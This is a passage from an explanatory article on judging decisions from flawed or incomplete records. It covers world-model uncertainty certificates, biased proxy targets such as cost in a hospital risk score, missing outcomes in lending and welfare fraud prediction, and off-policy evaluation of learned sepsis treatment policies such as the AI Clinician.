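Suppose there is only one kind of situation and two actions, the model predicts that the planner's choice is better by 0.2, and ε̂ is 0.05. If the behaviour policy took each action half the time, the coverage factor is √(1/0.5 + 1/0.5) = 2. The certificate is 0.2 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which passes. If the behaviour policy took *b* only 1% of the time and the planner's choice otherwise, the factor is about 10 and the certificate is about 0.2 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.3, which fails. The predicted advantage is the same, but *b* is now too rare in the records to support it.

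Kim and colleagues tested a version of the certificate for single decisions on a simulated task of pushing a block to a target. It passed 22% of decisions. On a scale where 0 is the best action and 1 is a random one, these had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they instead trusted the same share of decisions based on how closely the pixels matched real video, regret was higher for the trusted decisions (0.49) than for the others (0.26).

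Part of the certificate's success comes from distinguishing well-covered training sets from poorly covered ones. It passed 37% of decisions where coverage was high and 4% where it was low. Among the decisions of any one model, its rank correlation with regret was −0.40, weaker than the −0.67 overall but still far stronger than that of pixel accuracy, at about −0.03. The certificate also withheld 78% of decisions, and a hospital or a bank would need some other way to make those.

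A separate experiment supports measuring coverage from the data. Collecting recordings where the model was most uncertain reduced regret no more than collecting more from the old behaviour policy, and less than recording the missing actions. The model's confidence still has some value. A pessimistic rule based on ten world models came fairly close to CURE across four tasks, with a regret of 0.43 against 0.39 at low coverage. CURE has to estimate the behaviour policy from the records, so its measure of coverage can be wrong too.

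### Asking which future is plausible

If a model's own signals are unreliable, people might spot its mistakes. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing someone two imagined transitions and asking which is more physically realistic. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to a transition, they set the chance that a person prefers A to B at

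P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_B − ℓ_A)),

and adjust the model until it fits the answers. The question has to be about realism. Someone judging success might prefer a run through a maze that cuts through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner, and that answer would reward model exploitation.

The model already predicts most transitions correctly, so RENEW mainly queries states where several fitted networks make different predictions. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about states chosen uniformly at random raised it to 93.2%.

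In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules of each environment supplied the answers rather than people, so the results show what perfect judges could achieve. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested only small grid worlds and simple control tasks. They measured the accuracy of the predictions but didn't check whether a policy optimised in the repaired model did better. Comparisons also carry little information, so learning a model from nothing took about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

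The method probably suits robots better than lending, because people can easily see that a wall is solid but can't tell by looking that a group's forecast default rate of 10% should be 25%. RENEW also produces few questions about mistakes that all the networks share, because its uncertainty measure tends to miss them.

### Blind spots that give no warning

Networks in an ensemble often make the same mistakes, because they have the same design and learn from the same data. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) fitted an ensemble to an artificial curve that swings rapidly up and down over part of its length. The networks failed to learn this part in much the same way, so their predictions were similar and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. Their errors instead raised the estimate of random noise in the data, although there was almost none. Comparing forecasts with held-out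 outcomes separately for each kind of case can expose this fault. A confounder or a wrong proxy is harder to find, because the model's forecasts still match the held-out data.

Suppose 2,000 of the lender's applicants have low incomes. The officers approved 1,000 of them, and 100 of those defaulted. The model predicts a 10% default rate and a profit of £50 a loan, with a standard error of about £5.

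Two explanations fit these files exactly. The officers' choice may have had nothing to do with risk. In that case, the refused applicants would also default at a rate of 10%, and lending to all 2,000 would earn £100,000. Or the officers may have approved the applicants whose relatives had offered to help, and 40% of those they refused would default. Lending to everyone would then lose £50,000.

None of the usual signals separates these cases. Networks fitted to the files will all predict a default rate of roughly 10%, and subtracting two standard errors still leaves a profit of £40. Coverage is also excellent. The officers approved half the applicants with these recorded facts, so the coverage factor in CURE's certificate is only 2. Kim and colleagues rule this problem out by explicitly assuming that the records identify the effect of each action. A lender can expose the error by approving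 100 randomly chosen applicants from those refused. About 10 will default if the officers' choice was unrelated to risk, and about 40 if it depended on the relatives. In the second case the test costs about £10,000.

Random approvals would not expose a wrong proxy. Suppose the lender counts a loan as a default after three missed payments in a row. Of 1,000 approved seasonal workers, 300 miss three payments over the winter, but 200 of them catch up before the loan ends. The model predicts a 30% default rate and a loss of £50 a loan, so the lender refuses such applicants. At their true default rate of 10%, it would earn £50 a loan. More loans to seasonal workers would still show a 30% default rate, because the lender would still count three missed payments as a default. To detect the error, it has to follow late payers to the end of the loan and measure how much they repay.

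The table compares these two groups with the lender's rare group, of whom it had approved only 12.

| Check | Rare group | Low incomes, relatives' help unrecorded | Seasonal workers, wrong default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between fitted models | Probable warning | No warning | No warning |
| Coverage in the records | Warning | No warning | No warning |
| Held-out files | Too few to tell | No warning | No warning |
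| Random approvals | Supply the missing data | Expose the error | No warning |
| Following late payers to the end | No warning | No warning | Exposes the error |

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) try to measure the risk from a confounder. They call it delphic uncertainty, and it remains even with unlimited data and no randomness in the outcomes. Their method fits several models that each contain a hidden factor and reproduce the records, then penalises actions whose predicted value differs between the models. In the lender's case, lending to everyone with a low income is worth £50 a loan under one explanation and −£25 under the other, and that gap is the warning. Pace and colleagues report better policies on a sepsis simulation and on hospital records. But the gap depends on which hidden factors the fitted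 models allow for, so the warning depends partly on the modeller's assumptions. The loan officers already know about the relatives, and asking them how they chose would cost the lender less than any of these methods.

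## Can proxies and missing outcomes be corrected?

A lender may have to use data it knows is flawed, and the correction depends on the flaw. If it counts seasonal workers' winter arrears as defaults, it is measuring the wrong thing for every borrower and needs a better measure. If it has no repayment records for the 4,000 applicants it refused, even a correct measure covers only 60% of applicants. The lender then has to make an assumption about the missing people or find a way to observe a few of them.

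### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

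The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, a score that treats the two groups alike should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

which means that patients with equal scores are equally ill on average. With cost in place of H, this nearly held. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. It failed for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results than white patients with the same score.

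The model did not use race as an input. The bias came from using cost as the target, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, so the likely reasons include difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. A more accurate forecast of cost would have had the same bias.

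People often quote the finding that a fair score would raise the Black share of the patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no model knows in advance. A more realistic test kept the inputs and the training method and changed only the target:

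| Target of the model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

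The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The 84% figure somewhat overstates the correction's success, because the new target includes health and success is measured by health conditions. The count of conditions is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the file, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap is wider than the measured one. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, and changing the target does not test that.

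### When nobody has recorded anything better

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because the hospital had recorded illness separately from spending, and because they had the model's inputs, scores and target, which vendors rarely share. For crime there is usually no second column. Leaving aside wrongful arrests,

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence),

and court files contain only the left-hand side. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 people released in one district are re-arrested and 20 of every 1,000 in another. People in the first district may offend twice as often. Or 100 in every 1,000 may offend in both, with police catching 40% of them in one district and 20% in the other. A model fitted to arrests will give the first district twice the risk in either case, and no amount of further arrest data will separate the two explanations. A missed court date is a much better target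 in this respect, because the court sees for itself who fails to appear.

Child-welfare agencies have a similar problem with re-referral, which depends on whether a neighbour, teacher or nurse reports the family again. A family in frequent contact with public services is seen by more people who might report it. Foster placement is no better as a target, because the agency helps decide it. Hospital records of injuries would give an independent check, but they miss neglect and most less serious harm.

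A court can partly correct for biased arrest data by predicting only violent offences, which victims may report more consistently. Surveys of victims can show how far arrests misrepresent crime in an area, but they don't give a corrected outcome for any one defendant. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend testing how far a conclusion depends on the strength of a bias nobody can observe. If police in one district could be up to twice as likely to catch an offender as police in another, policing alone could explain an arrest rate twice as high. An arrest rate five times as high would still mean offending was at least two and a half times as common there.

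### The range for the lender's default rate

Missing outcomes are easier to reason about, because a missing default rate has to lie between 0 and 100%. Of the lender's 10,000 applicants, 6,000 got loans and 10% of those defaulted. If *q* is the default rate the 4,000 refused applicants would have had, the overall rate is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × *q* = 6% + 0.4*q*.

The default rate among all applicants would be 6% if all the refused applicants would have repaid and 46% if none would. More loans of the same sort would not narrow this range as long as the lender kept refusing 40% of applicants. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from 1989 onwards.

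The lender can narrow the range only by making assumptions. It might assume that its officers are no worse than chance, so the refused applicants would default at least as often as the approved. This raises the bottom of the range to 10%. Most people would accept this assumption for the whole pool, though it could be false for a group that the officers refused out of prejudice. The lender might also assume that the odds of default among the refused are at most three times those among the approved. The odds among the approved are 1 to 9, so the odds among the refused are at most 3 to 9, which makes *q* at most 25% and the overall rate at most 16%. The range is now 10% to 16%, but its upper limit depends on the lender's choice of three.

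### Filling in and reweighting

The most common corrections produce a single number. Imputation fills in each missing outcome with a guess, often based on the outcomes of approved applicants with similar forms. Reweighting leaves out the refused applicants and gives more weight to some of the approved ones. If π(*x*) is the share of applicants with recorded facts *x* who got a loan, each approved applicant with those facts counts 1/π(*x*) times.

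Suppose the form splits the lender's applicants into two groups:

| Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 4,500 | 270 (6%) | 1,000 |
| First-time borrowers | 1,500 | 330 (22%) | 3,000 |

Imputation assigns a default rate of 6% to refused past borrowers and 22% to refused first-time borrowers, which adds 720 defaults to the 600 on record. Reweighting counts each approved first-time borrower three times and each approved past borrower about 1.2 times. Both methods give 1,320 defaults, or 13.2% of all applicants.

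The two repairs agree because both assume that approved and refused applicants with identical forms are equally risky. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", although the decisions themselves need not be random. An unrecorded confounder, such as a relative's offer to help, would violate it. Both repairs also need overlap, meaning that π(*x*) must be above zero for every kind of applicant.

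A cruder form of imputation assumes that every past refusal was correct and records each refused applicant as having defaulted. A model trained on such data learns to repeat the officers' decisions, so it doesn't help a lender who hoped to improve on them.

### Lenient officers and random approvals

Differences in leniency between decision-makers can narrow the range without any assumption about why applicants were refused. The New York bail study used lenient judges for a related purpose. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants to an unusually lenient team, which approves 1,800 of them, and 360 of those default. Only 200 outcomes are missing, so the default rate among the 2,000 is between 18% (if none of the 200 would have defaulted) and 28% (if all of them would have). Because the team's applicants were chosen at random, the same range applies to all 10,000, give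 or take two or three percentage points for chance.

The reweighted estimate of 13.2% is well outside this range, so the officers must have been using information that isn't on the form. The range of 10% to 16% was also wrong. Each assumption the lender added made its answer look more precise but moved it further from the truth.

This comparison also works only if the rota is really random and the team does not affect repayment by, for example, offering easier terms or chasing late payers harder. If those conditions hold, the lender can already conclude that the refused applicants would default at a rate of at least 30%. That is well above the 20% at which a loan breaks even, so approving all of them would lose at least £50 a loan. Some group among them might still be worth approving.

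The lender can learn more by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approves 400 and 152 of them default (38%), the estimated overall default rate is about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 23%. At the lender's prices, the 400 loans lose £36,000.

| Assumption or evidence | Overall default rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% | Too wide for most decisions |
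| The refused are no safer than the approved | 10% to 46% | May be false for some groups |
| Their odds of default are also at most three times as high | 10% to 16% | Somebody has to choose the limit |
| People with identical forms are equally risky | 13.2% | Officers may use facts off the form |
| A lenient team with randomly assigned applicants | 18% to 28% | The team may affect repayment |
| 400 random approvals | 19% to 23% | Costs money and harms some borrowers |

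### Comparing rules without the missing outcomes

A lender can sometimes show that one rule is better than another without knowing the default rate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, compare algorithms by the error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the shares of the two groups that receive a given decision. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other does better on one of these three measures without doing worse on another. The comparison matters legally because American employment law can forbid a selection procedure that harms a protected group if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well.

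Let λ(*x*) be the unknown chance that a person with recorded facts *x* and no recorded outcome would have had outcome 1. With no assumption about selection, λ(*x*) could be anything from 0 to 1 for every *x* and for each group, which gives infinitely many cases to check. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that checking a single case is enough, namely

λ(*x*) = *a*\*(*x*),

where *a*\*(*x*) is the existing algorithm's yes-or-no decision. This assumes that every missing outcome would have proved the existing algorithm right. If the algorithm is off the frontier even then, they can construct one alternative that lowers the error rate in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap in decisions. They also calculate the largest improvement that anyone could guarantee.

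Suppose 100 applicants submit identical forms. The existing algorithm would refuse all of them, but loan officers approved 70, of whom 60 repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, refusing everyone would be wrong for 60 people and approving everyone would be wrong for 40. Approving everyone therefore makes fewer errors, whatever the 30 would have done. If the officers had approved only 40, of whom 35 repaid, either policy could make fewer errors, depending on the 60 missing outcomes.

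The proof treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. It also excludes any kind of applicant with no recorded outcomes, or outcomes of only one sort, so it does not apply to people whom officials have always refused. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and a statistical test for this part and applications to real data are still in progress.

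Reweighting locates the whole frontier if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of person had some chance of being observed. This holds whatever loss is assigned to each kind of mistake. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that unrecorded "soft information", such as interviews and free text, can mean that outcomes are not missing at random.

### Patients whose recovery nobody can observe

Many people resuscitated after cardiac arrest arrive at hospital in a coma. If doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies without anyone learning whether they would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 comatose cardiac arrest patients at one American centre. For 1,650 of them (62%), nobody knows whether they would have recovered because life support was withdrawn.

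They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled these patients. Some used only the hospital's records, while others used estimates from an international panel of 38 specialists. Three specialists reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking if treatment had continued. The table shows five of the ten models. AUC measures how well each model ranks patients. Doctors often treat a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing life support.

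| Treatment of patients with hidden outcomes | AUC on known outcomes | Share of hidden-outcome patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and reweight the rest | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the most optimistic of three specialists | 0.926 | 0.6% |

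On patients with known outcomes, the ten models were practically indistinguishable. But for 323 patients with hidden outcomes (19.6%), at least one model estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another estimated it above 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so shifting every forecast up or down could not reconcile them. For one patient, the optimistic-specialist model estimated a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients estimated under 5%. For another patient, the second model's estimate was the higher one.

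Schoeffer and colleagues call this label indeterminacy, meaning that developers have no principled way to choose among the possible labels. But the ten methods are not all equally reasonable. The two models that conflict most disagree on 202 patients. One assumes that every withdrawal was right and the other copies labels from similar patients, and both methods are crude. Without them, any two models disagree on at most 61 patients, which is still serious when a forecast may lead to the end of treatment. The researchers also converted each specialist's rating to the top of its range, so a chance of 5% to 10% counted as 10%, which makes the forecasts of the specialist-based models more optimistic.

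Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, asked how far a model can satisfy both kinds of evidence. They had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 with hidden ones, including some who died of other causes, such as organ failure, before anyone could tell whether they would wake. Their training loss is

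L = L_known + λ × (average of (forecast − specialists' estimate)² over hidden outcomes),

where L_known penalises errors on known outcomes, with extra weight on poor ones if the researchers choose, and λ is here a weight on agreement with the specialists.

With λ at zero and no extra weight on poor outcomes, the model had an AUC of 0.882, and its forecasts for hidden-outcome patients differed from the specialists' estimates by 41 percentage points on average. With both weights high, the AUC was 0.884 and the difference fell to about 5 points. But the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts on known outcomes, rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Since 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, forecasting a 68% chance of recovery for every one of them would score about 0.22. The model that agreed best with the specialists was thus much worse than a constant guess on known outcomes.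 AUC didn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

Neither model is clearly right. The first was trained mostly on patients whom doctors considered worth treating, so it probably overestimates the other patients' chances of recovery. The second was trained on the judgments of specialists, who may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting something that people can verify, such as how specialists judged similar cases, and showing doctors where the forecasts depend on arbitrary choices. This approach does not forecast recovery itself for these patients, but it is more honest than giving a single percentage.

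### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Predicting welfare fraud involves both a doubtful proxy and missing outcomes. In Amsterdam, staff decide which applications for benefits the enforcement team should investigate. The city built a model, Smart Check, to help them investigate fewer honest applicants and stop more unlawful payments. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes a model that uses 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The model learned from historical data which applications had needed further investigation. The need for investigation is a proxy for whether a claim was unlawful, and findings exist only for applications that someone chose to investigate.

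Amsterdam took more care over bias in its welfare fraud model than Rotterdam or France did. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a Rotterdam model that ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, also by Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam admits that it never ran code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency admits that it never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam did test its model, and The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that an early version unfairly targeted migrants and men, which the developers tried to correct by reweighting the training data. The city then concluded that the revised model treated groups more equally than its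 staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better at picking out applications worth investigating.

From April to July 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications. One employee checked each of the model's flags, another carried out any investigation, and a third made the decision. The pilot's results contradicted the earlier tests. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and The Digital Speaker reports that the model now unfairly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The city found the system "still not fair and effective", according to an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, and abandoned it. The register gives September 2023 as the end date, but the entry still lists fairness and effectiveness among the model's advantages.

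Reweighting by group can even out a model's flags on old files, but it cannot change what investigators looked for or reveal what they would have found in applications they never opened. If staff had investigated migrants more closely in the past, nobody could tell from those files how large a correction was needed, and too large a correction would shift the errors onto Dutch nationals. Such an overcorrection could explain the reversal, but so could a change in who was applying, or chance in a pilot that lasted only a few months.

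### Evidence that a repair has worked

Predicting the recorded outcomes well is poor evidence that a repair worked, as the ten cardiac-arrest models show. A corrected proxy needs testing against a measurement that wasn't used in training, preferably one that the deciding institution doesn't produce. For the hospital score, blood pressure and blood sugar would be a stricter test than another count of chronic conditions. If people who are equally ill by those measures still get different ranks from the repaired score, the new target is also flawed.

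The most convincing evidence that a model has been corrected for missing outcomes comes from people whom the old policy would have turned away. The lender could keep half of its 400 random approvals out of training and compare their repayments with the repaired model's forecasts, separately for past and first-time borrowers because errors in opposite directions could cancel out overall. When nobody can collect such outcomes, developers can refit the model under each plausible assumption about them and count how many decisions change. If few change, the choice between those assumptions matters little, though all of them could still be wrong.

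A corrected forecast may be accurate and still not help anyone. A study cited by Liu and colleagues suggested that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students' success. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a new target would select sicker patients, but a hospital would have to compare those patients with similar patients chosen under the old score to show that they became healthier. It would also have to repeat the comparison later, because outcomes can shift in response to the policy.

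Doctors cannot withdraw life support at random to test a forecast of recovery. They might learn something from hospitals that wait longer before withdrawing it, where more patients have time to wake. But ambulances don't take patients to hospitals at random, so a higher recovery rate at these hospitals could also mean that their patients arrived with less severe injuries.

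## Can a policy be judged before it is used?

A hospital with a new treatment policy wants to know how many patients would survive under it before using it, but its records show only what happened under its doctors' decisions. Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating a new policy's results from data recorded under another policy. Much of the evidence on how well it works concerns sepsis, in which an infection makes organs fail. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They adjust both many times over several days and learn only at the end whether the patient survives.

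### Model-based, weighted and doubly robust estimates

One method is to fit a world model to the records, roll the new policy out in it and average the results. These estimates vary little from one sample of patients to another, but they tend to be too high. Developers have usually optimised the policy against the same model, which leads to model exploitation and the optimiser's curse.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a striking example. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 for each four-hour step. The average stay was 13 steps and 21% of patients died, so the doctors' own policy was worth about

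0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) ≈ 30.

The model valued its learned policy at about 70. If no patient had died, the value would have been about 51, so reaching 70 would also require the average stay to fall by about half.

Importance weighting needs no model of the patient. It gives more weight to recorded histories that the new policy would have made more likely. If π is the new policy and β the behaviour policy, the weight of one patient's history is

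*w* = [π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) / β(*a*₀ | *s*₀)] × [π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) / β(*a*₁ | *s*₁)] × … × [π(*a*_T | *s*_T) / β(*a*_T | *s*_T)],

with one ratio for each decision. If doctors give a drug to a quarter of patients in some state and the new policy would give it to half, a patient who received it counts double at that step. The estimated value of π is the average of *w* × *R* over all patients, where *R* is a patient's total reward.

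This average is unbiased if the records include every confounder, the records have overlap and the analyst knows β. Nobody knows β in a hospital, so analysts estimate it from the records, and errors in that estimate multiply from step to step.

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's forecast and corrects it using the model's errors on real patients. Working backwards from the last decision, it calculates

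*V*ₜ = V̂(*s*ₜ) + ρₜ × [*r*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

V̂ is the model's forecast under the new policy, Q̂ is its forecast given the action the patient actually received, and ρₜ is the ratio for that one decision. The bracket contains the model's error. If either the model or the estimate of β is right, the result is right on average. An unrecorded confounder can make both wrong. There is also little evidence to correct the model when few patients received the treatment the new policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues found that, in this situation, the doubly robust estimate retained some of the model's overestimate.

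### How ten decisions use up 10,000 patients

Many learned policies recommend one action in each state, so the probability π is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. A single disagreement with the doctors therefore reduces the weight of a patient's whole history to zero. If the doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of ten steps, one history in 1,024 keeps a nonzero weight, or about ten out of 10,000.

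| Agreement at each step | Left after 5 steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 313 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
| 95% | 7,738 | 5,987 | 3,585 |

In the first row, if the doctors chose the recommended action with a probability of one half each time, every remaining patient has a weight of 1,024. If eight of the ten survived, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%. If another sample contained 14 matching patients, of whom 12 survived, the estimate would be 123%. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues got unweighted estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

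Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. It gives 80% and 86% in these two cases. But it introduces some bias, which is worst in small samples. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) measures the loss of data by the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four. To keep more histories, Sun and Tang soften the policy before evaluating it, so that it takes the originally recommended action 90% of the time and otherwise imitates the doctors. The estimate is steadier, but it describes a slightly different policy from the one the hospital would use.

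### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They trained it on records of 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and ran the final test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units.

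Komorowski and colleagues divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables and grouped similar steps into 750 states. The policy could choose one of five doses of fluid and one of five doses of vasopressor, which made 25 possible actions. The world model was a table of how often each action led from one state to another. They left out transitions seen fewer than five times, so the policy could recommend only treatments that doctors had used fairly often. They built 500 versions with different sets of states and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit.

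In the other hospitals' data, weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician's policy an estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors' 56.9, on a scale from −100 if everyone died to +100 if everyone lived. Because the only rewards are for survival or death, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. By this estimate, better dosing of two familiar treatments would have prevented about half the deaths. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed for 10 to 15 years, which makes a gain of this size hard to believe. Testing on other hospitals' records protects against the luck involved in choosing the best of 500 models, but not against a bias present in both sets of records.

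Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients were least likely to die when their doctors happened to give the recommended dose. Mortality rose as the actual dose moved further above or below the recommended one, so the graph was U-shaped. Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the AI Clinician, drew the same graph for a policy they had learned from the Boston records. They got U-shaped curves again for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

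This happens because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the doses a policy can recommend are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give, so the difference between the recommended dose and the actual dose mostly measures how much a patient received. The graph would look much the same for almost any policy.

### How withholding treatment earns a good score

The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records therefore show poor results for aggressive treatment and contain almost no data on minimal treatment, which led the algorithm to select minimal treatment. The AI Clinician's rule against rare actions should limit this problem. Its policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients actually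 received them 17% of the time.

An evaluation can miss the fault because its data also contain no untreated severe patients. Suppose the doctors at the invented hospital, where treatment had looked harmful, now treat all 100 severe patients, and 40 die. Of the 100 mild patients, one of the 20 treated and eight of the 80 untreated die, as before. The overall death rate is 24.5%, and treating nobody would raise it to 35%.

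Importance weighting gives every treated patient a weight of zero, because a policy of no treatment would never have treated them. The 80 untreated patients each get a weight of 1.25. Dividing their weighted deaths by their total weight gives a death rate of 10%, so the worst policy appears to save more than half the patients who now die. The weights add up to only 100 for 200 patients, a clear sign that they represent only half the hospital's patients, but weighted importance sampling divides by that total, so the estimated death rate doesn't show the problem.

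Gottesman and colleagues saw this in the real data. By one weighted estimate, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed better than every other, including the doctors' own. For the learned policy, only 25 of 3,855 test patients on average had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were probably among the least ill. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

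The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The results changed considerably with the metric and with the definition of states and rewards, and random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones.

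A further problem is that medical records don't always show why doctors stopped a treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, and that the records don't distinguish this from stopping because the patient has recovered. A model can learn the wrong lesson from these cases, and a standard measure of prediction error doesn't detect the mistake.

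Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove such patients by excluding anyone whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data and who died within the next 24 hours. But this would also exclude a patient who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early, while keeping patients who survived the same decision. The rule could therefore make stopping vasopressors look safer than it is.

### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

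A more recent study, OVISS, looked at the single decision of when to add the drug vasopressin in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Doctors usually start with another vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may add vasopressin later. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The rule would have added vasopressin for 87% of these patients, whereas their doctors added it for 31%.

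Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when the doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group with a death rate of 41%, about the average in these hospitals, this would mean a rate of roughly 36%. Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule in the outside hospitals. But among 628 Californian patients kept out of training, its estimates of the gain ranged from −48 to 129, too wide to support either policy.

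To assess the risk from an unrecorded confounder, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, the smallest association the confounder would need with both treatment and death to explain the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in these patients, analysts approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Turned round so that it exceeds 1, this gives

RR ≈ √(1 / 0.81) = 1.11, and E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)] = 1.46.

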